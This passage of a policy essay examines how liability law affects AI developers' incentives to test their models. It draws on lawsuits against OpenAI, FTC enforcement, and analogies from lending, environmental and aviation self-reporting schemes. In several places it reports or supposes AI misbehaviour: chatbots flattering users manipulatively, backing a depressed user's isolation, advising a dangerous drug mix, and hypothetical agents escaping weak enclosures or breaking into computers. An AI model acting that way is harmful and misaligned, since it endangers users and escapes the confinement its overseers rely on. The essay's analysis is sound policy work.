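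Florida also alleges that OpenAI brought forward the release of another model, GPT-4o, to beat Google by a day, and cut months of testing to one week. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who asked for more time. A member of the team that checks for catastrophic risks later admitted that the process had been "squeezed". This evidence exists because OpenAI had a safety team that objected. A plaintiff suing a company where nobody asked for more tests would have no such refusal to show a jury.

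A plaintiff can also use the absence of a document as evidence. After OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in 2023, lawyers investigated the events. Citing a *New Yorker* article, Florida alleges that the lawyers never produced a written report and that people close to the inquiry thought it had been designed to limit transparency. Lawyers who avoid putting findings in writing, as many do after cyberattacks, risk letting an opponent argue that they were hiding something.

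Florida's complaint lists offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing" as an unfair practice. That one line is the complaint's most important allegation for a developer that never tested. If the court accepts it as a violation in its own right, Florida's consumer law will contain something close to a duty to investigate. The state would not have to prove what a better test would have found, the requirement that defeated Mildred Valentine's claim over her breast implants. It would still have to show that the practice offended public policy and was unethical, oppressive or substantially harmful to consumers. Florida describes many injuries and deaths, so the court may never have to decide whether poor testing would be enough without them.

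Florida relies on outside tests as well. In one study, researchers posed as teenagers and asked chatbots about drugs, diets and self-harm. Another study found that chatbots, including ChatGPT, usually supported a fictional depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month. Anyone can run such tests on a public chatbot, so results can exist even if the developer runs no tests of its own.

In late September, Florida asked the court for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, Bot Mutiny reports. If a judge granted the order, an ordinary consumer lawsuit would have produced a requirement much like the outside testing that Congress is still debating.

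### Medical advice and the eight states

At least eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to the Associated Press, the states say ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

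The complaint about medical advice resembles the case of Tomas, and a real death that Florida describes resembles it more closely. Sam Nelson, a young man from Texas, died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him that it was safe to combine kratom, a herbal drug, with the anxiety medicine Xanax. His parents have sued, and to win they will generally have to link the advice to his death. A state that accuses OpenAI of misleading people about safety can cite the same conversation as an example without proving what caused the death, but it would have to prove causation to recover damages for the death.

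A developer can also learn of danger by monitoring users. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). A developer that reviews conversations for threats may have to explain why it did not call the police, while one that reviews nothing can say it did not know, unless a court decides that it should have been looking.

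### Federal consumer law

Bot Mutiny reports that the Federal Trade Commission has confirmed it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The Commission can act against deceptive practices, and against unfair practices that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury. It can therefore act against an unfair practice before anyone has been harmed.

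Since the 1970s, the Commission has also required companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims about their products before making them, which amounts to a duty to test what they advertise. If Halden advertised its chatbot as safe for managing medicines without ever testing it for that, the advertisement could be illegal even if the chatbot turned out to be faultless. The rule would not apply if Halden made no claims about medicines, and a vague promise such as "we take safety seriously" may be too general to require proof.

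The Commission usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of these general bans. It typically obtains an order requiring the company to change its behaviour, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. The inquiry has not yet led to a public case against a developer over safety testing.

### Claims by injured people

Private lawsuits combine several legal theories in case one fails. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, alleges strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, as well as unfair competition and negligent undertaking. Negligent undertaking generally applies when someone takes on the job of protecting others and does it carelessly. A company that runs a safety programme badly can therefore be more exposed to liability than one that never started a programme.

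Plaintiffs in these cases also cite internal warnings. Seven suits filed in California in November 2025 claimed that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early "despite internal warnings" that it was manipulative and dangerously flattering, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide, filed one of the suits. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) treats that case as an early guide to how product liability claims against AI developers might work.

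Warnings matter most for punitive damages, which in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Consciously disregarding people's safety can qualify. In Grimshaw v. Ford (1981), the jury heard that Ford's own crash tests had exposed the danger of the Pinto's fuel tank, and that the company had sold the car without making inexpensive repairs. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Without the crash tests, proving that Ford knew of the danger would have been much harder.

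California's law on defective designs, by contrast, gives manufacturers a reason to test. Under Barker v. Lull (1978), once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A manufacturer with no test results has little evidence to offer. The table applies these rules to Halden, assuming that a court treats its chatbot as a product.

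| Claim | Harm needed | If Halden never tested | If Halden found the fault and released anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, brought by a state | None for penalties | Exposed if it claimed to have tested, or in some cases if it had no basis for claiming safety | Exposed if it told users the chatbot was safe |
| Public nuisance | A serious threat to many people | May escape if the court requires actual knowledge | The test result proves knowledge |
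| Negligence | Injury | Tomas must show that a test would have led to a repair that saved him | Tomas must show only that a repair or warning would have saved him |
| Defective design | Injury | Halden must defend the design without data | Halden must explain away its own data |
| Punitive damages | Injury | Hard to win without signs that Halden suspected the fault | A serious possibility |

In the last row, Halden is clearly better off without the test. A company might accept a higher chance of paying ordinary compensation to avoid that risk, especially if it expects an angry jury.

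### Should courts use negligence or strict liability?

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule for AI developers and add a rule for malfunctions. American product law already has a malfunction rule. If a new car's steering suddenly locks, the driver does not have to identify the broken part, because steering rarely locks unless something is wrong with the car. A court can infer a defect from the accident after ruling out other likely causes.

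If Halden never tested its chatbot, a malfunction rule would help Tomas because he would no longer have to prove that testing would have prevented the harm. He could point out that the chatbot forgot a medicine he had mentioned an hour earlier, a failure at the task it was performing. Halden could reply that its chatbot sometimes makes mistakes, as doctors do, and that a mistake is not always a malfunction. The rule works better for an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer, because nobody can plausibly call that normal operation.

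If Halden tested, found the fault and released the model anyway, Tomas would hardly need the malfunction rule. Ordinary negligence would cover most of his case, and the test result might also support punitive damages. The malfunction rule therefore reduces the legal advantage of not testing, because it makes a company that never tested easier to sue, but it doesn't remove the extra legal risk that comes with testing.

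Weil doubts that negligence liability is enough. A court asks whether the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution, but for the most advanced models there may be no known precaution that works. If nobody knows how to confine capable agents reliably, a jury might find that the developer acted reasonably despite the accident. Judges are also unlikely to ask whether the company should have built the model at all, or spent more on basic safety research. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm even if it had taken reasonable care, and would leave those decisions to the developer.

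Under Weil's approach, Halden would owe Tomas the same compensation whether it had never tested the chatbot or had released it knowing of the fault. Halden would therefore gain nothing by avoiding test results, provided that people like Tomas could prove that the chatbot had hurt them. Most may be unable to prove this, and strict liability does little to make it easier.

Weil would also use punitive damages to deter catastrophes whose damages no company could pay. Developers would pay for those risks when a smaller accident revealed them, even if they had shown no malice. Suppose that testing agents in a weak enclosure carries a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, for an expected harm of $10 million. If such testing causes a smaller break-in one time in ten, a court would add $100 million to the damages for each break-in.

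A developer that had not tested its enclosure would pay this too, so it would gain much less from not knowing. A developer that knew the enclosure was weak and carried on would pay the same amount for the catastrophic risk, and would also face any punishment the law already imposes for conscious disregard. Tomas would probably get nothing extra, because forgetting a medicine is not a sign of a coming catastrophe.

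The one-in-100,000 figure would be hard to establish, because experts disagree enormously about such figures and a jury would have little to guide it. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and that juries may not use them to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. If a break-in did $2 million of damage, an extra $100 million would be 50 times the compensation. Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation, which might still not survive a constitutional challenge.

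Defenders of negligence add that strict liability could discourage useful products. If an AI model saves many lives but its developer collects only a small part of that benefit, making the developer pay for every injury might keep the model off the market. A court applying negligence can weigh the lives saved against the harm. The worry about losing useful products is weaker for careless experiments inside a company, because safer experiments would give the public most of the same benefit.

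Courts are also arguably not ready to apply either rule. Judges still disagree about whether software is a product, few have handled a dispute over an AI evaluation, and a model can be withdrawn from sale before a lawsuit over it ends. Early settlements further slow the development of case law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

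If a developer never tested its model, this uncertainty leads to years of argument about products, causation and what a test might have shown. The uncertainty gives much less protection to a developer that tested, found a fault and released the model anyway, because a jury can understand an ignored warning without first learning how the model works.

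## How can the law reward looking without excusing what is found?

The lawsuits against OpenAI draw heavily on the company's own reports, so a lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safer not to have any. Legislators can respond by protecting firms that look for hazards or by putting pressure on firms that don't. Protection may let a firm leave a hazard unfixed, and pressure may lead it to run tests it doesn't intend to act on. The five devices below, which come from lawmakers and scholars in other fields, are attempts to avoid both problems.

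### Keeping self-tests out of court

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics. A bank can check its branches by sending in testers who pose as borrowers. A Black tester and a white tester with matching finances visit the same loan officer, and the bank compares how the officer treats them. If the officer regularly encourages the white testers and puts off the Black ones, the bank learns something useful but also creates strong evidence against itself.

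In 1996 Congress made the results of voluntary self-tests privileged. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's current rule, *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, bars applicants and government agencies from using the results to prove a violation of the Act. But if the results show that a violation more likely than not occurred, the bank keeps the privilege only if it takes action that is reasonably likely to remedy the violation's cause and effects. It might change a policy, retrain the loan officer and compensate any real applicant whom the test identified as a victim.

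A judge can read the results in private to decide whether the bank has done enough. Many lenders wanted the law to accept any correction they had chosen in good faith. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1997), which introduced the rule, rejected this because lenders would then have decided for themselves whether they had done enough. Some lenders also wanted to discard their test records if they did not claim the privilege. The Federal Reserve made them keep the records for 25 months so that they could not destroy a bad result instead of fixing the problem.

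The privilege covers only new information, such as the testers' experiences. It does not cover a statistical analysis of a bank's existing loan files, although most lenders who commented wanted it to. They argued that reviewing real loans was the best way to find discrimination. Civil rights groups replied that inspections and the threat of lawsuits already gave banks enough reason to review them. Bank regulators pointed out that most large banks were already auditing themselves without a privilege, often by reviewing loan files. A broader privilege might therefore have hidden audits that would have happened anyway. The Federal Reserve admitted it was hard to know which effect would be larger, and kept the privilege narrow.

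There is little evidence that the privilege has led to much testing. In NCRC's *Statement on the Need for An Interpretive Rule* (2022), a group of financial technology companies and consumer advocates wrote that lenders rarely run self-tests. The group blamed fear of self-incrimination, confusion about what the law allows, and worry that applicants would give up if asked about their race. It gave no figures, and because it was asking for clearer guidance, it had a reason to stress the confusion.

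Some of the fear is reasonable. A bank loses the privilege if it voluntarily shows the results to a regulator or uses them to defend itself, and the privilege does not apply to a lawsuit brought only under state law. The Federal Reserve wanted to let banks share results with regulators and still keep them from private plaintiffs, but the housing department, which had to issue a matching rule, thought Congress had not allowed this.

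The value of a privilege also depends on the liability it protects against. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Bureau adopted a rule that it will no longer use statistical evidence of unintended bias to enforce the Act. The rule took effect on 21 July and, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains, treats the Act as not covering neutral practices that happen to hurt one group more. A lender now has less to fear from discovering such an effect, but also less reason to look for one.

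A similar privilege for AI would protect the results of Halden's two-week test if Halden repaired the fault. It would not protect a search of Halden's stored conversations, even though that might be cheaper and would show what real users experienced. The lending rule also excludes any test that a law requires. If legislators copied that exclusion and then made Halden's test compulsory, the privilege would no longer cover the results.

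Halden could take advantage of such a rule by testing very little. Under the lending rule, the scope of the test generally determines the scope of the repair, so a bank that tests only mortgages can limit its corrections to mortgages and does not have to search old files for other victims. The bank can also keep a result secret without repairing anything if the result points to only a 40% chance of a violation, because repair is required only when a violation is "more likely than not". But the bank cannot hide the test's method and scope, so an opponent can find out how narrow the test was.

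### Lighter penalties for firms that report themselves

A regulator can also offer a smaller penalty to a firm that reports its own violation. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that this need not weaken deterrence. Suppose the fine for a violation is $10 million and the regulator catches one offender in five, so an offender expects to pay $2 million. If confessing reduces the fine to just under $2 million, a firm that breaks the law will confess, and the violation will still cost it about as much as it would have expected to pay before.

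The regulator saves money because it does not have to investigate firms that have confessed. A regulator that inspects one in five of 1,000 firms makes 200 inspections. If 300 of those firms have broken the law and all confess, it inspects one in five of the other 700, or 140. Firms that dislike risk also prefer a known penalty to the chance of being caught. But the regulator must keep inspecting, because a firm with no chance of getting caught has no reason to confess.

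Kaplow and Shavell assume that firms know what they have done, but a firm that has to search for its violations needs a larger discount. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Halden has broken a rule without realising it, and that finding out would cost $100,000. If it doesn't look, it expects to pay 10% of $2 million, or $200,000. If it looks and has to pay $2 million for any violation it reports, its expected cost is $300,000. Looking is worthwhile only if the penalty for a reported violation is below $1 million.

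A discount that large would make breaking the rule cheaper. The regulator could prevent this by raising the fine for firms it catches. With a fine of $20 million, Halden would look if the penalty for reporting was below $3 million.

The Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy offers an even larger discount. An environmental penalty usually has one part based on how serious the violation was and another that takes back what the firm saved by breaking the law. EPA waives all of the first part if the firm meets nine conditions, and 75% of it if the firm meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic search. The extra 25% therefore directly rewards looking. The agency can still collect what the firm saved.

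The firm must report the violation within 21 days, usually correct it within 60, and prevent it from happening again. The 21 days start when any employee or agent has a reasonable basis for thinking a violation may have occurred, so a manager cannot delay the deadline by ignoring an engineer. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm, and anything the firm found through monitoring the law already required.

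Firms do use the policy. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* counts 538 voluntary disclosures and audit agreements with new owners, covering violations at 957 facilities. But in *Big field, small potatoes*, Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) compared the violations firms disclosed with those inspectors had found and concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. More than 90% of the violations firms disclosed from 1994 to 1999 concerned reporting and record-keeping, according to *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*. Paperwork mistakes may be the easiest for a firm to find, or firms may be disclosing whatever is cheapest to fix.

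Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that among facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, those that joined the policy and promised to police themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The improvement appeared only at facilities that already had clean records, and inspectors then visited those facilities less often. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that firms that reported themselves had earned the lighter scrutiny.

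Firms chose whether to take part, so some might have improved anyway. Toffel and Short suggest that a confession is informative because a firm stands to lose by making one, whereas any firm can adopt a code of conduct. If so, a regulator that reduces that loss too much will learn less from confessions. Toffel and Short also found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to report themselves after recent enforcement activity, though other research found no such link.

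An AI developer could report several late filings to earn a reputation for honesty, hoping that nobody will inspect its models. A regulator can prevent this by reducing the penalty only for the reported violation and continuing to inspect as usual. The exclusion for serious harm is harder to get right. If Halden discovered that its chatbot had already put people in hospital, a policy like the environmental one would not reduce its penalty, so it would have less reason to investigate injuries than near misses. But without the exclusion, a company could escape punishment for hurting people by reporting the harm promptly.

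### Pilots who report their own mistakes

American aviation has a similar scheme for individuals. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

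The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will not fine or suspend a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days.

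The protection does not apply to deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots who lacked the necessary skill or qualifications. It also does not apply if the FAA has found that the pilot committed another violation in the previous five years. A report can therefore protect a pilot from punishment for landing on the wrong runway by mistake, but not for a crash.

NASA has received about two million reports. They cannot show how common a mistake is, because nobody has to report, but they reveal hazards that inspectors would probably never see. The scheme also benefits from the fact that pilots risk their own lives when a hazard goes uncorrected. That advantage would be hard to reproduce in AI, because an engineer at Halden does not share the danger to users.

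A version for AI could protect an engineer who reported switching off a safety check by mistake, while leaving the company liable for any harm. It would need a body outside the regulator to receive the reports. The company might try to get its staff to report hazards through this channel, without the company's name attached, when it should have reported them itself. Legislators could avoid this by stating that an employee's confidential report does not satisfy the company's own duty to report.

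### Making an untested firm disprove causation

In 1997, the American law professors Margaret Berger and Wendy Wagner proposed a harsher approach to makers of toxic products, who benefited when nobody could prove that a chemical caused a disease. Berger would have held manufacturers liable for failing to develop and share important information about the risks, without requiring proof that the substance can cause the victim's kind of illness. Wagner's more moderate proposal, in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, was for courts to presume that a product had caused the victim's injury if its manufacturer had not done basic safety tests. The manufacturer could then try to prove otherwise.

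No American court seems to have adopted either proposal as a general rule, but judges have done something similar in particular cases. In Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool in California. The motel had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one, and nobody saw what happened. The state's Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer.

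The English case Keefe v. Isle of Man Steam Packet (2010) is closer to the situation of a missing test. A ship's worker had lost some of his hearing, and his employer had never measured the noise, though it should have. The Court of Appeal said that a judge should view the worker's evidence generously and the employer's critically, because the employer's breach had left the court without measurements. This did not fully shift the burden of proof, since the worker's side still needed some evidence that the ship was too loud.

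The main objection is that firms would pay for harm they did not cause. Suppose 1,000 of Halden's users go to hospital in a year with bad drug interactions, and the chatbot's advice caused 50 of the cases. If Halden has never tested the chatbot and cannot tell which cases those are, it might have to compensate all 1,000 people, 20 times the number it harmed. To avoid that bill, Halden might stop the chatbot from discussing medicines at all, and users would lose its good advice too.

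Mildred Valentine's case shows that this danger is real, since later studies of breast implants found no significant link with her kind of disease. Under Berger's proposal, manufacturers might have paid for many such illnesses before those results came out. Supporters can reply that a manufacturer could avoid this by doing the research early, which is a good answer when the missing test takes two weeks but a weak one when the harm takes ten years to appear.

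A court could greatly reduce the overpayment by first asking claimants for some evidence. Tomas could produce the conversation in which the chatbot recommended the pills, but most of the 950 people whose illness had nothing to do with Halden could not produce one like it. The European presumptions on defects and causation similarly require a claimant to show that the defect or causal link is likely.

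A firm could also escape Wagner's presumption by doing the minimum. The presumption depends on someone defining the basic tests, and once Halden had run those, the company would have little reason to run better ones.

### Protecting outside testers

Halden has less to gain from avoiding a test if somebody else can run it. Anyone can talk to a public chatbot for an hour and see whether it forgets which medicines they take. But many companies' terms of service forbid attempts to make a model misbehave, and a researcher who tries may lose access or get a letter from a lawyer.

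In December 2023 the image company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, who had been showing that its model would reproduce scenes from well-known films. In March 2024 *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed two protections for people who test models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Companies would promise not to sue them, and would either promise not to close their accounts or let an independent body decide who qualified for protection. More than 300 researchers and other supporters signed an open letter backing the proposal.

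Computer security already had such protections. Many software companies invite outsiders to look for flaws and pay them for what they find, and in 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. Researchers asked for a similar exemption from American copyright law to study bias and other faults in AI models, but the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024.

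AI companies have since adopted parts of the proposal. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid selected outsiders to defeat the safeguards that stop their models from helping with dangerous weapons. Under the safety chapter of the European Code of Practice, developers should give some independent evaluators free access and should not sue those who meet its conditions on good-faith testing. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs security reward programmes for other companies, published a standard promise of protection for AI researchers. It is unclear how many developers have adopted it, and a company can usually withdraw a voluntary promise.

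A developer can also use such a programme to control what outsiders look for. It may invite tests for weapons but not for bad medical advice, require testers to keep their findings secret, or give them too little time. Testers paid by the developer may avoid upsetting it. Longpre's proposal deals with the first two tactics better than a reward programme does, because it protects researchers the developer did not choose.

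The best evidence on who should choose and pay the testers comes from India. Industrial plants in Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on soot and dust. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues found that the true figure was 59%. They then ran an experiment in which some plants got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors reported much more accurately, and the plants they visited cut their pollution.

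The plants reduced pollution because a regulator read their reports and could punish them. An independent researcher who finds Halden's fault has no such power, but publishing the result would put pressure on Halden and make it very hard for Halden to tell a court that it had not known about the fault.

### Records that a court can read

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think the law should require developers to document their work. They distinguish rules about what a developer may do with a model from rules about how the developer works. Poor understanding of a danger may be a reason to delay banning a model, but it is a reason to quickly adopt rules that produce evidence. They list 15 such policies, including reports on internal risk assessments, independent testing and monitoring after release.

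Casper and colleagues' twelfth policy would let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. If three other companies had tested their chatbots in hour-long conversations and Halden's file contained nothing similar, Tomas's lawyer could put the four files side by side. Halden and its competitors would each have a reason to keep up with the best of them. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the rules of Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in February 2025, none had this policy.

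Lawyers often tell cyber investigators not to write reports, a problem that a legal duty to keep records is meant to address. Casper and colleagues quote similar advice to engineers from the legal website FindLaw, which warns that an email about a possible design flaw "may later implicate the company". A firm that keeps no records is safer in court when records are voluntary, but it breaks the law when they are required.

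*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues more optimistically that good records help careful developers. Makers of aircraft software must document their work throughout the software's life, which the paper argues has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. It also cites interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers in which researchers found that thorough records can reduce a nuclear operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. This is plausible for a developer whose records show that it found and fixed its problems, but it doesn't help one that has found a fault it cannot afford to repair.

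Staff may still write less than they know. A law can require Halden to record each test and its result, but it can hardly require an engineer to write down a private suspicion. Two engineers can agree in conversation not to run a test that worries them, and the file will look complete. AI evaluation software can save every question and answer automatically, so a rule against deleting those logs, like the one for lenders' self-tests, would be easier to enforce than a rule about what people write.

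The other worry is that firms will test only for show. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that the available evidence gave little reason to believe that companies' internal compliance programmes prevent misconduct. American law often gives a firm credit for having such a programme, for example through a lower criminal fine. But a court can see training courses and policy manuals much more easily than it can see whether they changed anyone's behaviour, so a firm can appear careful without taking real care.

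Kierans and colleagues report an extreme example from Japan, where researchers found that before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the people responsible for nuclear safety had followed formal procedures while practising "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Halden could similarly fill hundreds of pages with tests that it expects to pass.

Comparing a developer with its competitors would expose weak testing only if at least one competitor did better. If all the leading developers ran the same easy tests, their test records would match, and a court might take that as evidence of reasonable care. Outside testers would help, because a researcher who found the fault in an afternoon would show that the matching records were weak evidence of care.

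### Which devices lead to a repair?

The table compares the devices by what they would give Halden a reason to do.

| Device | Does it prompt a search? | Does it prompt a repair? |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege for self-tests | Weakly; it removes a reason not to test | Yes, if the firm loses the privilege by leaving the fault |
| Lighter penalties for self-reporting | Only if the discount exceeds the cost of looking | Yes, if correction is a condition |
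| Shifting the burden of proof | Strongly, up to the minimum that avoids the shift | Indirectly, because victims can use what the firm finds |
| Protection for outside testers | Outsiders do the searching | Only through publicity, customers, courts or a regulator |
| Compulsory documentation | Yes, for whatever the documents must cover | Indirectly, because a court can read about a known fault |

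Privilege and leniency reward a firm only if it fixes what it finds, but a firm that is content not to know can ignore both. The other three devices can influence a firm that would rather not look, but each relies on a court, a regulator or the public to make the firm act on what it finds.

Some of them also conflict. A developer cannot keep a test result privileged and also put it in a file that victims can read, so a legislator has to choose which results to protect and which to disclose. The law could make a basic set of tests compulsory and open to courts, and give a conditional privilege to voluntary research that goes further. Halden would then have to disclose the result of a required test of long conversations. But it could study a hazard that no regulator had thought of, such as the effect of its chatbot on lonely users over several years, without disclosing the results to opponents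 in court, as long as it corrected the problems it found.
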